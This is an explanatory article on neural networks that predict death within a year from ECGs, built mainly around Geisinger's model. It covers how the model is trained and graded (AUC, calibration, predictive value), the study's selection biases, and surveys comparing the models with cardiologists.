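# Can AI that predicts death from an ECG be trusted when nobody knows how it works?

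## What does a model that forecasts death from an ECG do?

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. The test is quick, cheap and painless, and large hospital systems hold millions of recordings. An ECG mortality model is a neural network, which is a very large formula whose settings a computer fits to examples. It takes one ECG and returns a score for the risk that the patient will die from any cause within a stated time, often a year. Researchers call this outcome all-cause mortality, and it includes deaths from cancer and car crashes as well as heart attacks.

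The model that made the idea famous came from Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system that trained a network on 1.77 million ECGs from almost 400,000 patients. The American Heart Association publicised it in November 2019 as one of two "preliminary" studies for its annual meeting, in a release carried by DOTmed as *Artificial Intelligence examining ECGs predicts irregular heartbeat, death risk* (2019). According to Geisinger, the network could identify patients at risk even when a physician had called their ECG normal, and three cardiologists who reviewed those traces generally could not find the pattern. New Scientist ran the story under a headline to the effect that nobody knew how the AI worked. Tangermann cited that report in *This AI Knows When You'll Die and Its Creators Don't Know How*, and Advisory Board, in the headline of *This computer can predict whether you'll die this year*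 (2019), also told readers not to ask how.

The headlines were partly right. The people who built the network know every calculation it performs, but they don't know what those calculations detect in the ECG trace. Following one ECG through the network helps show why knowing the calculations isn't enough to tell them.

### What the trace records

Each heartbeat begins as an electrical pulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. Electrodes on the skin pick up the resulting voltage differences, which are roughly a thousandth of a volt. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, and the machine combines their readings into twelve leads. Each lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from a particular angle, rather than a physical wire. Lead I, for example, is the voltage between the two arms. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) view the heart in the plane of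 the chest, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) view it in a horizontal slice. The trace rises when the pulse travels towards a lead's viewpoint and falls when it travels away, so the same beat looks different in each lead.

A normal heartbeat leaves three main marks on an ECG. The P wave is a low bump that appears as the two upper chambers activate. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that appears as the ventricles, the chambers that do the main pumping, activate. The T wave is broader and lower than the QRS complex and appears as the ventricles recover their charge for the next beat.

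A physician reads the rate and rhythm, then the timings. The PR interval shows how long the pulse takes to get from the upper chambers to the ventricles, the width of the QRS shows how quickly it crosses them, and the QT interval runs from the start of the QRS to the end of the T wave. The physician also looks at the shape of the trace, because a shift in the stretch between the QRS and the T wave can mean that part of the muscle is short of blood. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019) collected nine measurements and thirty named patterns from physicians' reports for *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, the preprint behind the Geisinger announcement. On average, the heart rate was about 75 beats a minute, the PR interval 163 milliseconds and the QRS 96 milliseconds. About 17% of the ECGs were labelled "normal", which, according to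 the preprint, does not mean that the patient had no heart disease.

A clinical report reduces the trace to about forty items, but the network works directly on the 30,000 voltages in the stored file. Geisinger's recordings held all twelve leads for 2.5 seconds and three of them (V1, II and V5) for ten seconds. The team converted older files with a lower sampling rate to 500 readings a second, so that every recording had 15,000 voltages from the short strips and 15,000 from the long ones.

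### From voltages to a score

Researchers train such a model on old ECGs from patients whose outcomes are known. Raghunath and colleagues used ECGs recorded from 1984 to 2018 and matched each one to hospital records and a death registry. They labeled an ECG 1 if the patient died within a year and 0 if the patient was still alive then. They left out patients they could not follow for that long. Of 1,775,926 ECGs, 194,845 (about 11%) were labeled 1.

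The network is convolutional, so its first layers consist of filters. A filter is a short row of weights that slides along the trace. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the trace value it lines up with and adds the results. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) fits at three positions on a stretch of trace with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and gives −1, 2 and −1. The network then sets negative results to zero, leaving 0, 2, 0, where the 2 marks the spike. On a flat stretch, the same filter gives zero. A second layer of filters slides along the first layer's output and can detect arrangements of spikes and slopes, a third works on the second's output, and so on.

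Geisinger's model has five branches. Each takes in three leads that the machine recorded during the same heartbeats, passes them through four or six such layers, and averages the results over time. The model then combines the branches' outputs, adding age and sex in one version, and further layers reduce the result to a single number, z. Finally, the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 0 becomes 0.5, and a z of 2 becomes 0.88.

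Nobody writes the filters by hand. The weights start out arbitrary, and the scores are worthless. For each trace the training program computes a penalty from the score p and the label y:

penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the patient died, the penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight in the network to lower the average penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this with 2,048 traces at a time, without anyone specifying what a P wave is, and stops when ten passes through the data have brought no improvement on a set of traces held back for this check.

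Someone still has to choose a threshold above which the system flags the patient. The Geisinger team mainly used 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the choice should rest on medical consequences, not statistical convenience. For instance, flagging everyone with a risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. This reasoning assumes that the score is a risk, but the figures below show that Geisinger's score isn't one.

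### How to grade the score

Studies usually report a model's performance as the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen one who lived. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three lived, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one patient who died and one who lived, the model orders all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

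Geisinger's model reached an AUC of about 0.85. AUC is different from accuracy. A rule that forecast survival for everybody would have been right for 89% of Geisinger's ECGs, but its AUC would have been 0.5. Gardner confused the two measures in *Medical AI can now predict survival rates*, taking the 0.85 to mean that the algorithm was right about survival in 85% of cases.

Some models, such as the AI-ECG risk estimator in Imperial College London's *An AI revolution*, predict when patients are likely to die rather than whether they will die within a year. For survival times, the counterpart of the AUC is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of death the model gets right. Suppose Ann died after two months and Bob after three years, while Cy moved away after one year and Dee was alive at five. Cy can't be compared with Bob or Dee because nobody knows how long Cy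 lived after moving, which leaves four comparable pairs. If the risk scores are 0.7 for Ann, 0.8 for Bob, 0.2 for Cy and 0.1 for Dee, the model gets only the order of Ann and Bob wrong, so the C-index is 3/4.

Once there is a threshold, other measures come into play. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die within the year:

| | Died | Lived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 720 |

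Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flags, here 75 of 100. Specificity is the share of survivors that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A flagged patient will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who do die, here 75 of 255, or 29%. This value depends heavily on how common death is. In a healthier group where only 20 in 1,000 die, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 15 correct flags and 196 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 7%.

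Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 200 patients and 20 of them die, it is well calibrated at that level. If only five die, it has overstated their risk fourfold.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every probability by 100. The five patients in the first example would then have scores of 0.009, 0.004, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. The AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest predicted risk would be under 1%.

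Two models in real use can have nearly the same AUC and still select very different numbers of people for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a British comparison of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. But at a threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and NICE Framingham selected 206, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

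Geisinger's scores also can't be read as probabilities, because of how the network was trained. Deaths were rare, so the team made errors on them count more. If the weights cancel the imbalance fully, the network trains as though half of all patients died, and a patient with the average risk of 11% gets a score of about 0.5. Multiplying the odds by 0.11/0.89 converts the score back to a probability. A score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which become 0.37 to 1, or a risk of about 27%. The published results fit this pattern. Only 39% of ECGs that scored above 0.75 came from patients who died within the year, but at least 75% would have if the scores were true probabilities. A doctor who read such a score to a patient as a percentage would greatly overstate the risk.

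Other clinical models show the same effect. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering about 606,000 patients, after balancing the two outcomes by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or creating artificial ones. The AUC barely changed (the largest average change was a loss of 0.01), but the predicted risks got clearly worse. They did not test weighted penalties, so the result applies to Geisinger's method only by analogy. The obvious remedy is recalibration, which fits a curve from scores to observed death rates, but it did not fully correct models trained on rebalanced data in earlier simulations that Andersen and colleagues review. The fault is not built into neural networks. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for blood clots in the deep veins, and the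 neural network was among the well-calibrated ones.

### What is unknown

The model's architecture and training procedure are public, and anyone with the model file can redo its calculation for a given patient, given enough time. The model is still opaque, in the sense that a person cannot restate that calculation as reasons that another person could check. A cardiologist cannot use a statement like "Filter 12 gave 0.8 and the next layer multiplied it by −0.3", even though it is true and complete.

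The model does not show which features of the trace carry the risk. In Digital Trends' *New cardiology A.I. knows if you'll die soon*, Brandon Fornwalt, a senior author of the study, called it "very difficult to know exactly what a neural network is using". The patients whom Geisinger's model flagged were older than the rest (74 on average, against 58) and had faster heartbeats, and 20% of their traces showed atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the upper chambers, against 3% of the others. These differences describe the flagged patients but do not show what the model used to flag them. A fast heartbeat may raise the score, or it may only accompany something else in the trace that does.

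It is also not known why those features, whatever they are, go with death. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty" is a bigger obstacle to understanding than the black box. By this she means a lack of evidence tying what the model has found to what happens in the world. Her example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated neighbourhoods, which is simple enough to run with coins. She argues that it explained nothing about real cities until researchers had gathered evidence on how people choose where to live. By that standard, even a transparent rule such as "risk rises with the width of the QRS" would not explain why a wider QRS goes with death. She seems right, but for ECG models the two problems are hard to separate, since nobody can collect evidence about a feature that nobody has identified. Scientific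 American has reported that researchers have looked for a better marker of risk for one narrower outcome, sudden cardiac death.

All this would matter less if the model made diagnoses. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a guideline for studies of such models, distinguishes diagnosis, which concerns what is present now, from prognosis, which concerns what will happen within some period. A diagnosis can be checked against what *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* calls a reference standard, another way of establishing whether the disease is present. If a network's output indicates a weak heart muscle, an ultrasound scan can confirm or rule it out the same afternoon, so the doctor doesn't need to know how the network produced that result.

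No scan can confirm that a patient will die within a year. The Geisinger team chose death as the outcome partly because registries record it reliably and it hardly depends on a physician's opinion. But the outcome is known too late to help the patient, and it proves little about that one forecast. If a patient with a 30% risk survives, the 30% may still have been right. Checking the model's accuracy requires the records of many patients.

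## How accurately did the first large model forecast death within a year?

Geisinger's model predicted death within a year with an AUC of about 0.85. How impressive that is depends on how accurate a much simpler forecast could have been for the same patients, and on which patients the team counted.

The preprint and the journal version report different results. The preprint, by Raghunath and colleagues, covers 1,775,926 ECGs from 397,840 patients. The journal version, *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data* (Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues, 2020), appeared in Nature Medicine. It used a different test and reported an AUC of 0.88. The figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

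### How the team tested the network

Four of the network's five branches take the twelve short strips, three each, and the fifth takes the three long ones. At 75 beats a minute, a short strip holds about three heartbeats and a long one about twelve, so an irregular rhythm is more likely to show up in the long strips. The filters can compare three views of the same beat within a branch, but not across the short-strip branches, because their strips come from different beats.

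A network this large can partly memorise its training examples, so its score on those examples is weak evidence of how well it predicts for new patients. The team therefore used fivefold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five groups, trained a network on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a new network until they had tested on each group once. "The model" is therefore five networks with the same design but different weights, and the preprint's AUCs are averages over their five tests.

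The team put all of a patient's ECGs in the same group, either training or testing. This matters because the average patient had four or five ECGs in the data. Suppose a woman had one on Monday and another on Thursday, and died a month later. If Monday's ECG were used for training and Thursday's for testing, the network could score well by recognising the shape of her heartbeat, which had been labelled 1 in training. That wouldn't help it predict death in a new patient.

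### How much the trace adds

The network reached an AUC of 0.830 from the trace alone. Adding age and sex raised this to 0.847, which means it ordered another 17 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. That gain is small given how much age affects survival. One likely reason is that the trace already contains much of the same information. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026), a review of thirteen studies, cites earlier work in which a network estimated patients' age and sex from the ECG.

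Finding out what the ECG adds requires comparison with a forecast that uses age and sex but no ECG. Cava Lab's *Benchmarking mortality risk prediction from electrocardiograms* (2025), which compared many configurations of ECG mortality models, recommends this kind of simple model as the baseline. The Geisinger team built one, but the preprint shows its AUC only as a bar in a chart and gives no number.

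The closest substitute is a Canadian study, *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms* (Sun, Kalmady and colleagues, 2023), which used 1.6 million ECGs from 244,077 patients in Alberta hospitals and emergency departments. Its models forecast the same outcome, death from any cause within a year, using different amounts of information.

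| Information given to the model | AUC in Alberta | AUC at Geisinger |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.716 | no number given |
| Standard ECG measurements | 0.740 | 0.77 |
| Standard ECG measurements, age and sex | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Trace | 0.812 | 0.830 |
| Trace, age and sex | 0.826 | 0.847 |

In Alberta, adding the ECG trace to age and sex raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.826. This is a large improvement: out of every 1,000 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, 110 more were ranked in the right order. The gain at Geisinger was probably substantial too, but nobody can work it out from the Alberta figure, because how well age predicts death depends on which patients are in the data. Age ranks patients rather well when they range from 20 to 90, but it can't rank them at all when everyone is 70.

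### The network against standard measurements

The Geisinger team also tested whether the network could beat a model trained on information hospitals already extract from every ECG: nine measurements and thirty named patterns from physicians' reports. *Artificial intelligence can predict AF and mortality from ECGs*, a Cardiac Rhythm News article on the conference talk, gave AUCs of 0.85 for the network and 0.81 for the other model when both also used age and sex.

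Comparing the network's 0.85 with the score for the ECG measurements overstates the network's advantage, because the 0.85 includes many ECGs that lacked a full set of measurements. On the ECGs that had a full set, the network with age and sex scored 0.831, and the measurements with age and sex scored 0.810. The network's advantage on the same ECGs was therefore 0.021, a little over half the apparent 0.04.

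With this much data, an advantage of 21 pairs in 1,000 is very unlikely to be luck, but it is a modest gain for giving up named inputs. A model that used inputs such as heart rate, QRS width and a physician's note of atrial fibrillation matched most of the network's ability to rank these patients. That model was also a complicated formula, so it would not have been easy to read either, but a cardiologist could at least have checked whether each input was right.

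In Alberta, the model using the ECG trace had a larger lead over the model using measurements, at 0.042 (0.826 against 0.784). Sun and colleagues used a newer type of network, which may account for some of the difference. They also gave their comparison model only numerical measurements, such as intervals and angles. Geisinger's comparison model received both the measurements and the patterns physicians had named, which probably carry information about risk that the measurements don't.

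### What the forecast means for 1,000 ECGs

To work out how many flags will be right, a doctor needs a threshold and a death rate, which an AUC does not provide. In one of the preprint's five test groups, 11.2% of ECGs came from patients who died within a year. At a threshold of 0.5, the network had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.77. The table applies these figures to 1,000 ECGs and does the same for 1,000 that a physician had called normal.

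| | All ECGs | Normal ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, patient died | 85 | 13 |
| Flagged, patient lived | 204 | 48 |
| Not flagged, patient died | 27 | 17 |
| Not flagged, patient lived | 684 | 922 |

Across all ECGs, the chance of death within a year is 11%. It is 29% (85 of 289) for patients the network flags and about 4% (27 of 711) for those it doesn't. The network separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, but seven out of ten patients it flags are still alive a year later.

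Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do when the model flags a patient. Brandon Fornwalt and Chris Haggerty, two of the Geisinger researchers, told Cardiac Rhythm News that a forecast could help inform referrals for palliative care in advanced chronic disease, or signal that more aggressive treatment may be warranted. These responses are nearly opposite, and the harm from a wrong forecast would differ too. Offering the 204 survivors an extra check-up would do little harm, but steering them away from treatment could do a great deal. Fornwalt and Haggerty had in mind a physician who weighs the score against other clinical signs. Judging by the numbers, that seems the least that would be needed.

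### Normal ECGs

The network had an AUC of 0.841 on the 297,548 ECGs that physicians had read as normal, almost the same as its AUC on the whole collection. This result drew the most attention.

At the same threshold of 0.5, however, sensitivity fell from 0.76 to 0.42, so the network missed more than half of the deaths among patients with normal ECGs. The AUC can still be high because it depends only on how the network ranks normal ECGs against one another. Normal ECGs tend to get low scores, so keeping the same threshold misses more of these deaths. A lower threshold for these patients would catch more deaths but cause more false alarms.

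The preprint reports a positive predictive value of 21% for normal ECGs, which implies that about 3% of them preceded a death within the year. A flag on a normal ECG therefore raises the patient's estimated risk sevenfold, from 3% to 21%, whereas a flag in the whole collection raises it less than threefold. This matters more to the individual patient than to the hospital, because few of the ECGs that preceded a death were normal. About 9,000 of the 297,548 normal ECGs did so, compared with 194,845 ECGs in the whole collection, so even a perfect forecast for normal ECGs would have covered fewer than one in twenty of the ECGs that preceded a death.

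Raghunath and colleagues also followed these patients for longer than a year and reported a hazard ratio of 6.6, meaning that flagged patients with normal ECGs died at 6.6 times the rate of unflagged ones. The figures in the table imply a ratio of about 12 for the first year alone (21% against 1.8%). The gap persists but seems to narrow with time, as one would expect from a model trained to predict death within a year.

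Results like these do not prove, as Musa and Musa conclude they do, that the algorithms identify complex patterns which standard ECG reading is not designed to quantify. A healthy 25-year-old and a frail 85-year-old can both have a normal ECG, and anyone who knew their ages would correctly rank their risk of death. A network that receives a patient's age, or can partly infer it from the trace, will do well on such pairs without finding any hidden sign of disease. The hazard ratio could also reflect age, since older people die at higher rates. Without the missing comparison with age and sex, nobody can say how much of the 0.841 comes from something in the trace that physicians overlook.

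### Which patients the figures describe

The team left out patients whom it could not follow for a year, which removed only survivors. If a man has an ECG in June and dies in October, he stays in the data because the death registry records his death, but if he is alive in October and then stops visiting Geisinger, he drops out.

If 1,000 people have an ECG, 80 die within the year, and the hospital loses track of 200 of the 920 survivors, the true death rate is 8%, but the rate in the remaining data is 10% (80 out of 800). A model with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.77 would then have a positive predictive value of 27% in the remaining data, but 22% among everyone who had an ECG. So the 29% in Geisinger's results is probably too high for the full group of patients who have an ECG, although the preprint doesn't give enough information to tell by how much.

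The effect on the AUC is harder to guess. If the people who stopped coming were mostly young and well, the study lost many easy cases, and the true AUC might be higher. It would be better to keep these patients and use the months for which their survival is known, as the C-index does with a patient who moves away. Cava Lab recommends networks trained on survival times, partly because they performed better in its comparison.

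The preprint's results are also per ECG rather than per patient, so a patient with twenty ECGs has twenty times the influence of a patient with one. Sun and colleagues point out that sicker patients have ECGs more often, and that doctors may record more in the last stage of life, when they monitor patients closely. A man who spends his final two weeks in hospital could add ten ECGs to the test, all labelled 1 (died within a year) and perhaps all easy to classify.

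To limit this, the Alberta team tested their network on one randomly chosen ECG per patient. This lowered the average age from 65.9 to 62.6, the share with atrial fibrillation from 15.5% to 9.2%, and the share with heart failure from 6.2% to 4.1%. Repeat ECGs must skew Geisinger's data in a similar way, so the 1,000 ECGs in the example above over-represent people who were already ill enough to need repeated tests.

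### The journal version

For the journal version, Raghunath and colleagues replaced cross-validation with a single split. They trained a network on 1,169,662 ECGs from 253,397 patients, then tested it on 168,914 other patients, of whom 14,207 died within a year. According to Musa and Musa, the full dataset had grown to 2,338,833 ECGs from 536,661 patients.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
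| Test | Five groups of patients in turn | One held-out group of patients |
| Death within a year | 11.0% of ECGs | 8.4% of test patients |
| AUC, all ECGs | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| AUC, normal ECGs | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Hazard ratio, normal ECGs | 6.6 | 9.5 |

A change in the test set could account for some or all of the rise from 0.85 to 0.88, so the rise does not show that the network had learned more. Each network in the preprint had up to 1.4 million ECGs available for training, more than the journal version used. The journal version describes its test set in patients rather than ECGs, and 8.4% of them died, against 11.0% in the preprint. Of the 168,914 test patients, 45,285 (27%) had a normal ECG, compared with 17% of the preprint's ECGs. These differences fit a test in which each patient counts once and the very ill no longer dominate. A wider mix of healthy and sick people is easier to rank.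 Changes to the network or the data may also have contributed to the rise.

The paper's abstract gives a hazard ratio of 9.5 for "the two predicted groups" without making clear which patients it covers. Musa and Musa list 8.1 for the full test set and 9.5 for patients with normal ECGs, so 9.5 is the figure to compare with the preprint's 6.6.

### One health system

Both versions tested the network only on Geisinger patients. Splitting by patient kept the people in the test out of the training data, but that data still came from the same hospitals. The same machines recorded the training and test ECGs, the same departments decided who needed one, and physicians with the same habits treated the patients afterwards. If the network had learned a pattern specific to Geisinger, such as a type of recorder used mainly on one ward, it would have scored just as well in either test.

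In the American Heart Association's release, the researchers called the size of the Geisinger database a key strength and said the findings should be tested elsewhere. Fornwalt and Haggerty were optimistic about moving the model to other hospitals because one version needs only the ECG voltages. That makes it easy to install, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions would be accurate for those hospitals' patients.

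Sun and colleagues trained a network with Geisinger's architecture on Alberta ECGs. It reached an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.826 for their own design. The result shows that the general method works in another health system, but it isn't an outside test of Geisinger's finished network, because the Alberta team trained new weights on local patients.

Using a standard checklist for prediction studies, Musa and Musa rated the journal version at low risk of bias but its applicability "unclear", which seems fair for a careful study of one health system. Since that early study, researchers have trained models on as many as 4.9 million ECGs, often on survival times, and seven of the thirteen studies in the review include tests on outside patients. Reported accuracy has hardly improved, though. The highest AUC in the review for death within a year is 0.894, about 0.01 above the figure Geisinger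 published in 2020, and differences between the patients tested could easily explain a gap that small.

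## Can cardiologists see what the model sees?

Physicians had read almost 300,000 of Geisinger's ECGs as normal, but the network could rank those patients by their risk of death. Raghunath and colleagues asked three cardiologists to look again, in case the traces held a visible sign that nobody had thought to check for.

### The 401 pairs

The team put together 401 pairs of ECGs, all of which a physician had originally read as normal. Each pair came from two patients matched for age and sex, only one of whom had died within a year. The cardiologists had to say which patient had died. Besides the traces, they saw each patient's age and sex, the nine standard measurements and the original reading.

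The cardiologists were right in 55% to 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then studied 240 pairs with the outcomes labelled, took the same test again, and scored between 50% and 75%.

The network was right about all 401 pairs because the team chose only pairs that the network could not get wrong. The team included a patient who had died only if the network's score was above 0.75, and a survivor only if the score was below 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each judge 80% of pairs correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If a researcher keeps only the pairs that A got right, A will score 100% and B will score about 80%, although they are equally good. The survey therefore can't show that the network forecasts death better than a cardiologist does.

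The selection also left out most of the patients who died. Among those with normal ECGs, the network gave 58% a score below 0.5, so at least that share could not have appeared in the survey.

### What the cardiologists' scores measure

In every pair, the patient who died also had the higher score from the network, so the survey results measure how often the cardiologists agreed with the network. If the network relied heavily on heart rate, for instance, a cardiologist who always chose the patient with the faster heart rate would do well, even if that rule worked poorly on other patients.

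The selection does help test whether the pattern is visible, though. These ECGs were all normal, but the network gave them very different scores. If it was responding to something cardiologists can see, the difference should have been easiest to see here.

The matching also helps, because when two patients have the same age and sex, a large gap between their scores has to come from their traces. But the survey can't show how often such gaps point to the right patient, because the team left out the pairs in which the gap pointed to the wrong one.

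Someone guessing on 401 pairs would score between 45% and 55% about 19 times in 20. The lowest first score, 55%, is at the edge of that range, and the highest, 68%, is far outside it. At least one cardiologist was therefore detecting part of what the network used, or something correlated with it. The claim that the cardiologists generally could not find the pattern fits the lowest score better than the highest.

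The second-round results are harder to interpret. The reader who scored 75% had scored at most 68% before and so improved by at least seven points, while the reader who scored 50% had scored at least 55% and so dropped by at least five. Perhaps one reader learned something from the labelled pairs and another was misled by them, but with three readers some of this could easily be chance.

The pattern may still be visible to people, despite the poor score after 240 examples. The network had up to 1.4 million ECGs to learn from, and cardiologists seldom find out which of their patients with normal ECGs died within the year. People may also need to know where to look. Researchers have since used artificial ECGs to identify a visible feature in lead aVL.

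### A fairer contest, with heart ultrasound

Geisinger also compared cardiologists with a network that predicts death from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the beating heart. In *A deep neural network to enhance prediction of 1-year mortality* (2018), vanMaanen, Raghunath and colleagues held back 600 patients from training, 300 who died within a year and 300 who lived. They drew both groups at random rather than selecting cases the network had predicted correctly.

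Two cardiologists and the network received the same video of each patient and the same ten facts from the patient's record. These facts included age, heart rate, blood pressure and left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The cardiologists then clicked "Alive" or "Dead".

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 50% die | Accuracy if 16% die |
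|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist 1 | 16% | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| Cardiologist 2 | 31% | 91% | 61% | 81% |
| Network | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The network was right for 75% of the patients and the cardiologists for 56% and 61%, but nobody had told the cardiologists that half the patients had died. In the collection the sample came from, only 16% had. The cardiologists clicked "Alive" for most patients, which is sensible in a clinic but lowered their accuracy in this survey. The last column of the table applies each reader's sensitivity and specificity to a group with a 16% death rate. Both cardiologists would then be right more often than the network. So would a person who clicked "Alive" every time, at 84%. vanMaanen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey does not represent a realistic clinical setting.

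However, the network was better than the cardiologists at separating patients who died from those who survived. If the team had raised the network's threshold until its specificity matched a given cardiologist's, it would still have identified more of the deaths than that cardiologist did.

A larger version of the study appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2021. A patent application by Fornwalt, Haggerty and colleagues (2021), *Systems And Methods For A Deep Neural Network To Enhance Prediction*, describes surveys of four cardiologists. One survey avoided the problem of the death rate by pairing each of 300 patients who died with a survivor of the same sex, within five years of the same age and within ten percentage points of the same LVEF. Choosing the older patient would have identified the one who died in only 43% of pairs, so the matching had removed age as an easy clue.

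The network picked the right patient in 82% of pairs, and the four cardiologists in 66%, 70%, 73% and 76%. After a correction for four comparisons, the network's lead was statistically significant over three of the cardiologists. This is much better evidence than the ECG survey that a network can predict better than a cardiologist when both have the same information. But the test used ultrasound rather than ECGs, and one video with ten facts is far less than a cardiologist would normally have.

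### Cardiologists with the network's help

Fornwalt and colleagues also tested whether the network could improve the cardiologists' forecasts. Each cardiologist saw a patient and answered "Alive" or "Dead". The cardiologist then saw the same patient again with the network's risk score and a map of the parts of the video that most affected the score, and could keep or change the answer.

| | Accuracy, alone → helped | Sensitivity, alone → helped | Specificity, alone → helped |
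|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist 1 | 69% → 76% | 61% → 71% | 78% → 81% |
| Cardiologist 2 | 65% → 74% | 49% → 66% | 82% → 81% |
| Cardiologist 3 | 65% → 71% | 42% → 56% | 87% → 87% |
| Cardiologist 4 | 62% → 67% | 41% → 53% | 83% → 80% |

All four cardiologists improved. Geisinger's press release, *Algorithm using echocardiogram videos of the heart outperforms other predictors of mortality*, put the gain in accuracy at 13 percent, and Health Imaging's *Geisinger doctors see 13% boost in all-cause mortality predictions* repeated the figure. In the patent application, however, 13 percentage points is the average gain in sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 6.5 points.

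The gain is still worth having. If cardiologists had only become more willing to click "Dead", their false alarms would have risen along with the deaths they caught, but average specificity hardly changed. In the study's main collection, about 146 of every 1,000 echocardiograms were followed by a death within a year. If the survey results held for such a group, cardiologists with the network's help would predict about 90 of those deaths instead of 70, while their false alarms would stay at around 150.

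The cardiologists changed 342 of their 2,400 answers, 249 of them for the better. They might have done better by deferring to the network more often. Fornwalt and colleagues combined the four cardiologists' answers into one score for each patient by counting how many had clicked "Dead". That score's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78 with the network's help, but the network alone reached 0.84 on the same patients. Part of the gap arises because a count from zero to four leaves many patients tied.

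The preparation may also have held the cardiologists back. Before this survey, they studied 80 examples with the network's forecasts and the true outcomes. The team had chosen the examples so that the network was wrong in half of them. This is a good way to show doctors that a model makes mistakes, but it made this network look much less reliable than it was. Half of the example patients had died, which may have made the cardiologists expect more deaths than they would in a clinic.

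The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the network's score, either. The cardiologists always answered first without the score and then immediately again with it, so some of the changes in their answers could have come from a second look at the patient. A comparison group that looked twice without seeing the score would have separated the two effects.

The map probably wasn't what helped them. When the researchers showed several of these maps to cardiologists, the cardiologists said they could find no patterns that would help them judge who would survive. They seem to have made better forecasts by using the network's number without seeing what it was based on.

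### ECG models, doctors and bedside scores

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests an ECG-only mortality model against doctors' own forecasts. The closest is *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), which has a clinician benchmark for several intensive care outcomes, including death during the stay. Its model combines ECG waveforms with clinical data, so the benchmark can't show how well a model using only the ECG would compare with clinicians. Adding the waveforms significantly improved the model's forecasts for 14 of 33 outcomes.

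It is easier to find comparisons with bedside scores, the formulas doctors use to grade how ill a patient is. Musa and Musa conclude that ECG models frequently outperform conventional risk tools. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model Integrating Electrocardiographic and Acute Physiology Metrics* reports that its model was better than conventional severity scores at distinguishing intensive care patients who died within 28 days from those who survived. But that model also uses clinical variables, which may explain its advantage. *Development and explanation of electrocardiogram-based deep learning for predicting short-term mortality* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an ECG model for heart failure patients with an organ failure score and a blood marker of heart strain. A doctor would weigh such results along with everything else known about the patient, so neither benchmark is equivalent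 to a doctor's forecast.

Some benchmarks are also easy to beat because they were designed for a different task. Geisinger said in a press release that the ultrasound network outperformed the pooled cohort equations, which doctors use to estimate the risk of future cardiovascular disease. In the patent application, those equations had an AUC of only 0.64 for death within a year. The Seattle Heart Failure score is a better benchmark because it predicts survival. Among patients with heart failure, it reached an AUC of 0.70 and the network reached 0.76. For the same reason, *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, favours direct comparisons on the same outcome over rankings across studies.

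### What a fair comparison needs

The study should select patients without regard to the model's scores. Ideally it would include everyone who had an ECG in some period, but the cardiologists would then have a lot of ECGs to read. About 3% of Geisinger's normal ECGs preceded a death within a year, so a study with 300 deaths would need about 10,000 normal ECGs. At one a minute, each cardiologist would spend 167 hours reading them.

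A smaller study could include every death and a random tenth of the survivors, then count each survivor ten times in the analysis. The doctors would need to know the usual death rate, and they should give a probability instead of clicking "Alive" or "Dead". Researchers could then compare the doctors' AUC and calibration directly with the model's, without mistaking a doctor's caution about predicting death for a lack of skill.

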